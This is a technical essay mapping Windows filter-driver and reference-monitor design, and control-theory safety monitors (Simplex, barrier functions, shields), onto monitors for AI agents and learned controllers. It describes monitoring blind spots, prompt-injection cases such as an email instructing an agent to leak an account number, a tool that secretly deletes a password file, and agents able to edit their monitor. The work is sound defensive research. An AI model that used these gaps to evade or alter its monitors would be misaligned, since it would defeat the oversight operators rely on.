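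In *PrimoCache 4.3.0*, a thread on a software maker's forum, SoNic (2023) asked about such a message. PrimoCache can keep newly written data in memory and write it to the disk later. Its support team answered that the driver blocks BypassIO while delayed writing is on, because a read straight from the disk could miss data still in memory. SoNic turned delayed writing off, and the command then named two other drivers. SoNic eventually turned delayed writing back on, and another user in the thread also preferred it to BypassIO.

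In that case the veto prevented wrong results. Problems are harder to notice when a filter's developer allows the bypass without much thought. In *Getting Warning in Event Viewer*, a forum discussion, the maintainer of an older filter wanted to stop a logged warning that the filter didn't support BypassIO. The maintainer was told to set the flag and pass the new requests through like any others the filter doesn't handle, and that a filter incompatible with the bypass for certain files can veto it for those. This is sound technical advice, but Windows can't check whether the developer has thought about which reads the filter needs. The developer of a security filter could declare support just to stop the warnings, and the filter would then stop receiving some of the reads it was meant to check.

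### Why a filter can't establish its own coverage

Ordinary programs can go around the filters by any of these routes. A game that loads its graphics through BypassIO is doing what Microsoft intended, and so is a database that writes directly to persistent memory. A security review that only considers hostile programs could therefore overlook these routes. The review would also have to be repeated when Windows adds a faster route, because a filter that received every relevant request in one version may miss some in the next.

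Microsoft's *FsRtlGetSupportedFeatures function (ntifs.h)* explains that a volume supports a feature such as BypassIO only if every attached minifilter supports it. *BOX Drive installs cbfsconnect2017.sys which disables support for Microsoft's Bypass IO (directstorage)* (2025), a user's report on Box's forum, describes an old filter that came with Box's cloud storage program and switched BypassIO off. BypassIO worked again after the user removed the program.

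Suppose that computer also had a security filter that was meant to record every read, and that its developer had declared support for BypassIO and never used the veto. While Box's program was installed, the security filter would receive a game's reads. After someone removed the program, the security filter would miss the reads that used BypassIO, even though nobody had changed the filter or its settings.

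The security filter's developer could prevent this by vetoing BypassIO. But when a program changes a mapped file on a DAX volume, there is no similar request to veto. The developer also can't control whether the filter is attached. Microsoft's *Dev Drive performance security and control for developers* (2023) presents the administrator's control over a Dev Drive's filters as a benefit to developers who use the drive.

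To establish complete mediation, someone has to check every route to the data and every setting that can change those routes. The same is true for a software agent that has more than one way to act.

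## What takes each layer's place when a learned model is in the middle?

A learned model could take the place of the function driver, with monitors above and below it. It could also take the place of the application that sends the requests, with every monitor below it. The choice affects what a monitor can check and how well the monitor is protected from the model.

### The model as the function driver

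According to OSR's *A Generic Device Class Filter Using WDF*, the function driver is usually the only driver that can process a device's requests. A learned model has a similar role. It is the component that turns a camera image into a steering angle in the vehicle, and "repair this program" into commands in the agent.

If the model is the function driver, an upper filter checks its inputs and a lower filter checks its output commands. The hardware at the bottom is the vehicle or the computer. According to Microsoft's *Filter Drivers*, lower filters typically redefine hardware behaviour to match expected specifications, so the lower position suits a monitor such as the braking rule.

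*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents with much the same layout. It divides an agent's surroundings into an untrusted input world, a protected agent core and an output world where the agent should have as few permissions as possible. The system labels and filters each input before it enters the model's context, the text the model works from. Before an action goes out, the system checks who is acting, whether the action fits the task and whether the permissions allow it. *AgentKernel* compares the input check to a device driver cleaning up data from hardware.

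Unlike this layout, a driver stack would deliver most of the model's input from below. Zou and colleagues count web pages and tool output as input, but an agent gets both by making requests. In a driver stack, the request for a web page would go down through the lower filters and the page would come back up through them, so the upper filter would never receive the page. A camera image also comes from below, as keystrokes do in the keyboard's stack. Only the user's instruction, or the vehicle's destination, arrives from above. An engineer who put all the input checks in an upper filter would miss most of the model's input.

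A bigger problem is that Windows relies on the function driver to be correct. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that all kernel-mode code shares one address space, so a faulty driver can overwrite another driver's data. A lower filter can check the requests it receives from a kernel-mode function driver, but it can't stop that driver from damaging the filter. Engineers add a monitor because they can't rely on the learned model to be correct, and a monitor the model could alter would fail Anderson's tamper-proof requirement.

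A model only outputs text or numbers, so it can't write to the monitor's memory directly. But an agent that can run commands may be able to edit the monitor's program or settings if it has write access to them.

*Ring-0 by Default*, named after the processor's level for kernel-mode code, places today's coding agents in roughly this privileged position. It treats the agent as an operating system and looks for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating systems textbooks. It finds that 11 have a counterpart with essentially the same behaviour and 65, most of them protections, have no counterpart. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and design, not on tests. Inside the agent, a user's request and a web page can both lead to actions with the user's full authority.

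### The model as the application

*Ring-0 by Default* says that most earlier work treats the agent as an application and builds an operating system beneath it. That design is closer to how Windows assigns trust. Microsoft's *Threat modeling for drivers* warns that any code on a user's computer, including downloads "of potentially dubious origin", could send a request to a driver, so kernel-mode drivers must validate data from applications. An application also has a private address space and can't reach the operating system's memory.

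*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) maps AI agents to operating systems in detail. The language model corresponds to the user, an untrusted actor. The agent runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, corresponds to the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed functions through which a program requests operating system services.

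The mapping doesn't give the runtime a kernel's protection. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four controlled file access and processed input at the same privilege level. An engineer who follows the mapping still has to separate the monitor from the agent, for example by running the monitor under an account the agent can't control.

The monitor also has to account for where a request came from. Windows marks each IRP as coming from user mode or kernel mode, but requests that arrive over the network carry the kernel-mode mark whatever their origin. Microsoft tells developers to check access for such requests instead of relying on the mark. Similarly, a tool call comes from the user's own software, but the model may have issued it because of text on a web page.

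The main drawback of this mapping is that it puts no monitor above the model, so the user's instruction reaches the model before any monitor can check it. Monitors can act only on the tool calls that follow, so they can block a harmful call but can't keep a harmful instruction out of the model's context.

Engineers can narrow this gap by treating inputs as reads. Windows collects keystrokes by sending read requests to the keyboard's stack, and an agent's software could likewise request each message or document through the monitor. The system Zou and colleagues propose also fits this mapping. In their overview, agent applications sit on top of the new layer, which stands between them and the models, tools and outside world, so the two mappings can describe the same software.

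If the model is the application, an agent's function driver is the tool server, the program that carries out tool calls. A vehicle's is the electronics that operate the steering and brakes. A monitor above the tool server receives a request such as "send this email", while one below it receives the resulting file and network operations. Treating the model as the function driver instead puts both monitors below the model, which makes this difference easy to overlook.

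The comparison with filter drivers fits the vehicle less well than the agent. Most devices can wait when an application stops sending requests, but the layer below a vehicle's model needs a command to carry out even when the model sends none.

Treating the model as the application is the better guide for placing monitors, because it puts the untrusted component outside the part that does the checking. The table follows that mapping:

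| Part | Windows | Vehicle | Software agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | An IRP, such as a file write | A steering angle and a throttle or brake setting | A tool call |
| Result | A final status and any data | The vehicle's movement, as its sensors measure it | The tool's output or an error |
| Layer below the monitor | The next driver and, eventually, the device | The steering and brake electronics | The tool server and the computer it uses |
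| Attachment point | A position in the driver stack | The connection between the neural controller and those electronics | A proxy between the agent and its tool servers |
| Completion path | Completion routines or post-operation callbacks | Sensor readings that return to the controller | The tool's output, which returns through the proxy |

The vehicle differs most in its completion path. In Windows, each result belongs to a particular request. Microsoft's *Returning FLT_PREOP_SUCCESS_WITH_CALLBACK* describes how a pre-operation callback can pass a pointer to the matching post-operation callback. A filter could use this to save a file's length before a write and compare it with the length afterwards. A proxy can do the same with a tool call and its output.

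A vehicle's sensors keep sending readings even when the controller hasn't sent a new command. If the vehicle drifts to the left, the cause could be the last steering command, an earlier one or a gust of wind. A monitor needs a model of how the vehicle moves to tell these apart, and this need affects what anyone can guarantee about a physical controller.

### A monitor as a state machine

A state machine is a system that is in one state at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines a monitor for language-model agents in this form. It has three parts:

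- an initial state *μ*₀
- a decision function *D*(*μ*, *t*, *a*) = (*r*, *μ′*), which takes the current state *μ*, a tool *t* and its arguments *a*, and returns a response *r*, either Allowed or Denied, with a new state *μ′*
- an update function *U*(*μ*, *ℓ*) = *μ′*, which changes the state after an event *ℓ*, such as reading an email.

In one of Dongol's examples, the state is the set *C* of tools that the agent may use. *D* allows a request if *t* is in *C* and denies it otherwise, without changing *C*. The agent has access to the user's account number and must summarise an email. It starts with *C* = {Inbox, Fetch}, where Fetch retrieves web pages.

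1. The agent asks to read the inbox. Inbox is in *C*, so *D* allows it.
2. The email enters the model's context. It comes from an untrusted source, so *U* removes Fetch, which leaves *C* = {Inbox}.
3. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. The model follows the instruction and requests Fetch.
4. Fetch is no longer in *C*, so *D* denies the request and the number stays private.

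The monitor doesn't need to recognise the instruction as malicious, but it would also deny Fetch after a harmless email. Dongol points out that a task that needs Fetch at that stage would fail.

The decision function corresponds to a minifilter's pre-operation callback, which has more options. Besides holding or completing an operation, the callback can determine whether the minifilter gets another callback afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Writing preoperation callback routines*. Dongol's function can only allow or deny, so it describes a veto monitor. Adding a response Replace(*a′*), which sends the request on with new arguments, could extend it to describe a rewriting monitor.

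For an untrusted read, *D* receives the name of the source but not the content, so it can't deny an email based on its contents. A pre-operation callback for a file read has a similar limitation, since the file system hasn't supplied the data yet.

The update function *U* matches a post-operation callback only in part. It runs after trusted inputs, allowed reads of untrusted content and the start of a new session. If *D* denies a read, *U* doesn't run, just as a minifilter that completes an operation itself gets no post-operation callback for it. But unlike a post-operation callback, which can use the operation's actual outcome, *U* doesn't run when an allowed tool call finishes. A call can change the monitor's state only through *D*, and its result records only whether the monitor allowed it.

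Suppose a monitor should let an agent send at most three emails. If *D* counts each email when it allows it, an email that the mail server rejects still uses up one of the three. A monitor that counted only successful emails would avoid this, but if the agent requested ten at once, all ten could pass before the first result came back. Counting at the decision is safer, provided the monitor handles one request at a time. Dongol assumes this, so an agent runtime that issues calls in parallel has to put them in order first. Pre-operation callbacks usually run in the thread that made the request, so several can run at once, and the developer has to protect any count they share.

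The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, which applies its policy Π to the predicted state Δ(*s*, *t*), also fits this definition. With the call's arguments included in *t*, its decision function is:

*D*(*s*, *t*) = (Allowed, Δ(*s*, *t*)) if Π(Δ(*s*, *t*)) = Allow, and (Denied, *s*) otherwise.

This monitor needs no separate update function, because it adopts the predicted state when it allows the call. If the tool then fails halfway, the monitor's state no longer matches the environment.

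Minifilters also keep state, but usually separately for each object, such as a file or volume. Microsoft's *Managing contexts in a minifilter driver* describes contexts, the data structures a minifilter attaches to these objects to preserve information between operations. It lists no context type for the program that made a request. To withdraw a permission from a program that has read untrusted data, as Dongol's monitor does with the agent, a minifilter would have to keep its own record of what each program had read.

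### ARM, a stack of fixed checks for tool calls

The Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) is a close existing counterpart to a filter stack. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, built it as a prototype proxy for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy presents the same tools to the agent as the real tool servers do, so neither the model nor the servers need to change. Each tool call passes through four layers in a fixed order:

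| Layer | What it checks | A call it would deny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hard boundaries | Fixed limits for every session | The 101st call to the same tool |
| 2. Provenance | Where the data in the call came from | An email with text from an untrusted source |
| 3. Schema-derived constraints | Limits based on the tool's list of parameters | A "comment" of more than 100 characters |
| 4. Manual policy | Rules that the operator sets for the session | A call to a tool that the operator has forbidden |

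Each layer returns Pass or Deny. The first Deny stops the evaluation, and the agent gets an error. If all four layers return Pass, ARM forwards the call to the tool server. When the result comes back, ARM records it with a trust level before returning it to the agent. No language model takes part in these decisions.

The provenance layer does the most complicated work. It keeps a graph of tool calls and the data that passed between them, with five trust levels that run from tool descriptions at the bottom to the operator's instructions at the top. A call is only as trustworthy as the least trusted data that led to it:

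MinTrust(*c*) = min *τ*(*u*), taken over all data *u* that contributed to the call *c*, where *τ*(*u*) is the trust level of *u*.

In one of Chinaei's tests, an agent read an untrusted email, reworded it with a formatting tool and tried to send the result. ARM traced the text back to the original email and blocked the message. A simpler version of the layer, which only checked whether the text had appeared in an earlier tool result, let the message through. The full version can also deny a call for following a refusal, because the refusal can give the agent information.

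Chinaei argues that ARM meets the three requirements for a reference monitor. ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and its enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read in full. The argument for complete mediation assumes that the agent can reach its tools only through the proxy, which depends on the deployment.

ARM's layers are less independent than minifilters. Different companies can write minifilters without knowing about each other's, while ARM's layers are all part of one program. ARM's layers also can't rewrite a call, and they have no callbacks of their own for the result. Instead, ARM writes every layer's verdict to a shared log, where each entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later changes are detectable.

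ARM also has the gap above the model. It ranks the user's messages above all tool output, and Chinaei leaves malicious users out of scope. When a user asks for something harmful, ARM can stop it only if one of the resulting tool calls breaks a rule.

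## What can a monitor guarantee about a learned controller of a machine?

A monitor can guarantee that a machine stays within a chosen set of safe states, whatever commands the learned controller sends. The guarantee depends partly on an accurate model of the machine. Control engineers have three main designs for such a monitor. The Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller when the learned one is about to take the machine out of the safe states. The safety filter changes an unsafe command just enough to make it safe, and the shield blocks actions that would break a rule about sequences of events.

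### Which states are safe?

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state consists of the gap *d* and the speed *v*. A state can be unsafe even when the gap is above zero. The car from the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so if it is moving at that speed only 20 metres from a wall, no command can prevent a collision.

A monitor therefore needs an invariant set, meaning a set of states in which the machine always has at least one available command that keeps it in the set. If the machine starts in the set and the monitor always picks such a command, the machine stays there.

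Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function *h*. A state *x* is in the set if *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, and the boundary is where *h*(*x*) = 0. They also give a way to construct *h* for a machine with limited brakes or motors. The engineer chooses a quantity *ρ* that must not fall below zero and an emergency manoeuvre *β*, such as braking or swerving. Then *h* is the lowest value that *ρ* would reach if the machine started the manoeuvre now:

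*h*(*x*) = inf *ρ*(*φ*(*τ*, *x*)), taken over all times *τ* ≥ 0, where *φ*(*τ*, *x*) is the state after *τ* seconds of the manoeuvre.

For the car, *ρ* is the gap and the manoeuvre is full braking at a rate *b*. The speed after *t* seconds is *v* − *bt*, so the car stops at *t* = *v*/*b*, after travelling *v*²/*b* − ½*b*(*v*/*b*)² = *v*²/(2*b*). The lowest gap is whatever remains at that point:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

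At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 8 metres per second squared, this gives *h* = *d* − 25, so the car must be braking fully by the time the gap is 25 metres. The set depends on the manoeuvre. A car too close to stop might still be able to swerve, so a monitor that relies only on braking will sometimes intervene earlier than necessary.

Invariance also doesn't guarantee that the car gets anywhere, because a car that never leaves its parking space counts as safe. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction between safety and liveness to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who drew it in 1977. Safety means that bad things don't happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do.

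### Simplex: switching to a fallback

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. With a learned controller in the first role, each cycle works like this:

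1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state *x′* that the command would lead to by the next check.
3. If the fallback could recover the machine from *x′*, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.
5. The learned controller gets control back once the machine has settled.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, write this as a single rule. With *C*ₗ for the learned controller and *C*ₓ for the fallback, the command is:

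*u* = *C*ₗ(*x*) if *x′* ∈ *S* and *t* ≥ *t*₀ + *T*, and *C*ₓ(*x*) otherwise.

Here *S* is the set of states from which the fallback can stabilise the machine without breaking a safety limit on the way. The fallback last took over at time *t*₀ and stays in control for at least *T*. Without this minimum time, the two controllers could alternate so quickly that the machine becomes unstable, even if each is stable on its own.

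Suppose the machine is in *S* now. If the learned controller's command would lead to another state in *S*, the fallback can still take over from there. If it wouldn't, the fallback takes over from the present state, which it can handle. This safety argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works.

The monitor needs the prediction in step 2 because a state that is recoverable now may not be by the next check. Suppose the monitor checks the car every tenth of a second, and the learned controller commands a steady 20 metres per second. At a gap of 26 metres the state is still recoverable, so a monitor that checked only the present state would allow the command. By the next check the gap would be 24 metres, which is too short to stop in. A monitor that predicts one step ahead switches at 26 metres.

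### Safety filters: changing the command as little as possible

When Simplex intervenes, it discards the learned controller's command altogether. A safety filter instead solves for the permitted command closest to the requested one.

To define which commands are permitted, let *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) be the rate at which *h* changes in state *x* under command *u*. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that, for a smooth *h* with a non-zero gradient on the boundary, a set is invariant exactly when *ḣ* ≥ 0 everywhere on that boundary. Ames and colleagues extend the condition to the inside of the set:

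*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*))

The function *α* is strictly increasing, with *α*(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. Nearer to it, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the boundary *h* may not fall at all. If every state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition, *h* is called a control barrier function. The filter then solves this problem at every step:

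minimise ½‖*u* − *u*ᵣ‖² over all available *u* with *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)), where *u*ᵣ is the requested command.

If the request already satisfies the condition, the solution is the request itself. In many machines *ḣ* depends linearly on the command, which makes finding the solution a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) mentions controllers based on quadratic programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

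For the car, let *u* be the acceleration, with negative values for braking. The gap shrinks at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so:

*ḣ* = −*v* − (*v*/*b*)*u* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*)

With *α*(*h*) = *γh*, the condition becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

*u* ≤ *b*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

In the table, *v* = 20, *b* = 8 and *γ* = 1 per second, and the learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Each row is a separate case at the same speed.

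| Gap (m) | *h* (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Filter's output (m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 35 | +6 | +1, as requested |
| 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 | −8, full braking |

At 60 metres the filter passes the command unchanged. At 35 metres it replaces the request to speed up with moderate braking. Choosing a larger *γ* makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With *γ* = 4, the car could hold its speed until the gap was 30 metres. For any *γ*, the limit never falls below −8 as long as *h* ≥ 0, so the brakes can always meet it.

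Using the gap itself as *h* would fail. Its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't contain *u*, so the condition would not limit the acceleration until it was too late.

Ames and colleagues point out that the condition also drives a machine back into the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it slightly outside. But this works only if a suitable command also exists outside the set, and for the braking car none does. At a gap of 24 metres, the filter would require braking at 8.4 metres per second squared, and the brakes can deliver at most 8.

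*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* shows why *h* has to include the limits of the machine. In a simulation, a car with a target speed of 22 metres per second came up behind one travelling at 10, and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind it. The first version of the controller kept that distance but accelerated and braked harder than the comfort limits allowed. The second used an *h* that accounted for a limit of a quarter of gravity, and it kept to both the distance and the limit by braking earlier. The paper also derives a function for keeping a car in its lane. It has the same form as the braking formula, subtracting the distance the car needs to stop drifting from the sideways room that remains.

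Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) list several practical problems with safety filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the motors. If the command doesn't enter the equations in a simple way, the optimisation may take too long. It may also have no solution, for example when two safety conditions conflict. Finding a valid *h* for a complicated machine with limited actuators is also an open problem.

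They also reject blending the learned and fallback commands. A blend is smoother than a switch but hard to prove safe, since the two commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the machine straight into it.

### Shields: enforcing rules about sequences

Engineers can write rules about the order of events in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "until" and "always" to ordinary logic. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that forbids an agent from choosing a certain action in three consecutive states. A shield is a component outside the learned controller that enforces such a rule by overriding actions.

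Building a shield starts with translating the rule into a safety automaton, a state machine in which some states are designated safe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that software typically does this automatically. In the example, the automaton only has to count how many times in a row the agent has chosen the action, and a count of three is unsafe.

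Blocking the third use is easy because the agent can always do something else. A physical machine may run out of safe alternatives, so the shield also needs a model of how the machine moves. Suppose a car moves along a row of cells that ends at a wall, which it must never hit. At each step, it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed.

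A car with a speed of 2 and no free cells left hits the wall even if it slows to 1, so a first pass through the possible states removes this one. A second pass removes the state with a speed of 3 and two free cells, because braking leads to the state just removed and with any other action the car hits the wall immediately. The passes continue until there is nothing left to remove, and the remaining states form an invariant set.

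Suppose the car has a speed of 3 and five free cells, and the learned controller chooses to keep that speed. The car would then have two free cells, too few to stop at a speed of 3, so the shield blocks the action. Braking would leave it with a speed of 2 and three free cells, which is enough room to stop, so the shield allows braking.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied this approach to controllers that learn by trial and error. The shield depends on the rule, a simplified model of the environment and the behaviour it observes, but not on the details of the learning algorithm. In most of the experiments, the shield improved learning. The main drawback was that the shield needed an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that this model is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state of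 the environment.

Shields share some origins with the reference monitor. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shields partly to the monitoring of running programs and partly to the formal supervision of feedback control software.

### A pendulum and a rover

In September 2025, Nesti and colleagues reported tests of Simplex on two machines. The first was a pendulum that stands upright on a motorised arm and falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Its learned controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters.

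The design comes close to meeting Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The neural network ran under Linux in one virtual machine, the monitor and the fallback ran in another, and a hypervisor kept the two apart. The Linux virtual machine had no direct access to the motor or the sensors, so every command had to pass through the monitor's virtual machine.

The monitor calculated a number, *x*ᵀ*Px*, from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and the arm, where *P* is a fixed matrix. Values below 1 meant the fallback could recover the pendulum. In one test, a push raised the number while the neural network was in control. The monitor switched to the fallback, and the neural network regained control after the number dropped below 0.1.

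Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proof. Their monitor checked the present state instead of the predicted one, because time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. This caused no failures in their experiments. They also simulated the pendulum from states along the edge of the region, varying its physical parameters by 5%, and the fallback recovered it every time. These results are encouraging, but the tests didn't cover every state.

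The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor while a monitor measured distances by laser. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped the rover. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the neural network's output, the monitor limited the rover's speed, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

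The rover had no proven invariant set. Its wheels slid on the smooth floor, so the team set the distances by experiment. They also made the side zones smaller than a cautious design would, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused too many needless stops.

### Following a path with injected faults

In a 2025 study, Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on delivery robots that must stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They stopped a controller's training early so that it would drive badly. On a simulated square track, it strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path. With Simplex around it, the largest deviation was 0.94 metres, but the average speed fell from 0.81 to 0.50 metres per second.

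The robot stayed within the limit, but the analysis behind the monitor was wrong. About 1.2 million simulations of the fallback had suggested that the deviation would never exceed 0.68 metres. The simulations used random paths, which had no turns as sharp as those on the square track.

The October 2026 study replaced sampling with a method that bounds every possible movement from a set of starting states. It also used two fallback controllers, a faster one and a slower one that could recover from more states. The team injected a fault by reversing the main controller's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor predicted one 0.05-second step ahead. The robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs, and its largest deviation was 0.98 metres.

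The real robot behaved differently. The team drove it around circles of three sizes, using each fallback alone and then both together. Added up over all these tests, the results were:

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation | Times a fallback took over | Violations of the 1-metre limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
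| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations described a robot that changes speed and direction exactly as commanded, but real wheels slip and motors take time to respond. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier, which left room for these errors. The team found how far ahead to predict by trial, so the proof covers only the idealised robot, and the evidence that the monitor works on the real one is experimental. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits to the equations in future work.

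In the last test, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead on an urban route. Excluding the start and end of the route, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in all three runs, and the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. Three runs are too few to say much about rare failures.

### Safe driving that fails the mission

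A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. In June 2026, Tsai and Hariri published a simulated test of this problem in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. A car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited budget. The researchers injected faults into the planner's commands, such as a skipped checkpoint.

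The monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if every predicted state is safe for the car and still allows it to finish the mission. Otherwise, it substitutes a cautious fallback that slows the car and follows the lane.

The faulty planner completed 44% of its missions over 108 runs per method. The rate was also 44% with a conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. The rate rose to 73% with the new monitor. This planner followed written rules, but a smaller test with a learned controller, at 36 runs per method, gave similar results: 28% alone, 25% with conventional Simplex and 75% with the new monitor.

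In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback had activated but couldn't save the mission, and 24 involved a failure of driving safety. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the limit was mostly the fallback's ability to recover, not the monitor's ability to detect faults. Their monitor predicts safety only a fixed number of steps ahead, which is a weaker guarantee than membership of an invariant set, and nobody had proved that the fallback could handle every state in which it might take over.

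### What every guarantee assumes

The three designs have four assumptions in common:

- **The model of the machine and its surroundings is right.** The braking formula assumes a constant braking rate and an obstacle that stays put. With a car in front, it also needs a limit on how hard that car can brake. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, show that under disturbances a larger, relaxed set stays invariant in place of the original. An engineer who can bound the disturbances can therefore move the boundary inwards by a matching margin.
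- **The measurements are right.** If the sensor overstates the gap by 2 metres, the car starts full braking at 23 metres instead of 25 and hits the obstacle at about 5.7 metres per second.
- **The actuators do what the command says.** The filter can demand 8 metres per second squared, but the proof needs the brakes to deliver it.
- **There is enough time.** A delay of 0.2 seconds before the brakes respond costs 4 metres at 20 metres per second. The monitor must also finish its own work before the next command is due.

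The experiments give some idea of how hard the last one is to meet. On the delivery robot, the monitor's decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, in a 50-millisecond cycle. The pendulum had much less slack, with a complete cycle, including the neural network, taking up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Its monitor could also switch to the fallback if the neural network's output arrived late.

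A monitor that gets its measurements from another learned model can be no more reliable than that model. Even with a perfect braking formula, it can brake too late if a neural network overestimates the gap from a camera image. Nesti and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the rover's monitor only laser data, which comes from direct distance measurements, and leaving the camera to the learned controller.

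A monitor can't always rely on distance measurements alone, because some rules depend on what an object is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving each learned component a written contract that states the sensor quality, delays and operating conditions it assumes. The component would have to report when those assumptions no longer hold. The monitor could then treat a missing or doubtful measurement as a reason to intervene.

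### What a filter driver lacks

A filter driver can also pass, change or refuse a request, but Windows provides no equivalent of *h* for determining which later states the filter could still recover from.

Most filter drivers need no fallback beyond refusing a request. If a filter refuses to let a program write to a file, the file stays as it was, so refusal works from almost any state. A moving car, however, keeps moving when a monitor blocks the controller's commands, so refusal alone may not keep it safe.

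Once a program has mapped a file on a direct-access volume, however, it is too late for a filter to protect the file, just as it is too late to brake at 20 metres. The filter has to refuse the earlier request to open the file for writing.

The filter's developer has to find such points by studying how Windows works. In principle, the developer could find them systematically with the method used for shields, which removes every state from which the filter can no longer prevent a forbidden change. But this would require a model of Windows that included every route to the file.

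## Where must a monitor sit to see everything a software agent does?

The position of an agent's monitor determines which actions it can check, much as a filter's position in the driver stack determines which requests it receives. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a test in which a coding agent had a tool named validate_patch for checking a proposed code change. The tool checked the change but also deleted a file that holds the computer's group passwords.

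A monitor that checked tool calls would have received only a harmless request to validate a patch. A monitor between programs and the operating system would have received the request to delete the file. If the agent had been working in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one, a monitor at the edge of the virtual machine might have received neither request, because the file never left it.

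### Three attachment points

| Attachment point | What the monitor receives | What it misses | How much meaning survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool call | The tool's name, its arguments and its output | What a tool or script does while it runs | Most of it |
| System call | File, network and process operations | Why a program performs them, and the contents of encrypted traffic | The program, the operation and its target |
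| Boundary of a sandbox or virtual machine | Files and requests that enter or leave | Whatever happens inside | The content of what crosses, but not the steps behind it |

A tool-call monitor can compare the agent's request with the user's task because both describe actions in similar terms, such as "send this report to the accountant." It is also easy to add, and companies already sell it. Amazon Web Services applies its AgentCore policies to all tool traffic through its gateway, but those policies don't cover anything an agent does by another route.

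The declared action may also poorly describe the real one. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that system calls have specified side effects, while tools have natural-language descriptions and undeclared side effects. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, warn that checking only the final tool call can therefore leave gaps. *Agenra* (2026) describes a tool-call monitor with a formally verified core, but states that the monitor's boundary doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code.

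Programs normally need system calls to open a file or a network connection, whatever language they are written in. A monitor at this level therefore receives a script's operations as well as the tool's own, but not their purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at this level as a compromised agent writing a malicious program. Network traffic is even harder to interpret. Installing a package and sending stolen data both appear as a connection to a numerical address, so system-call monitors often add a proxy that decrypts the requests.

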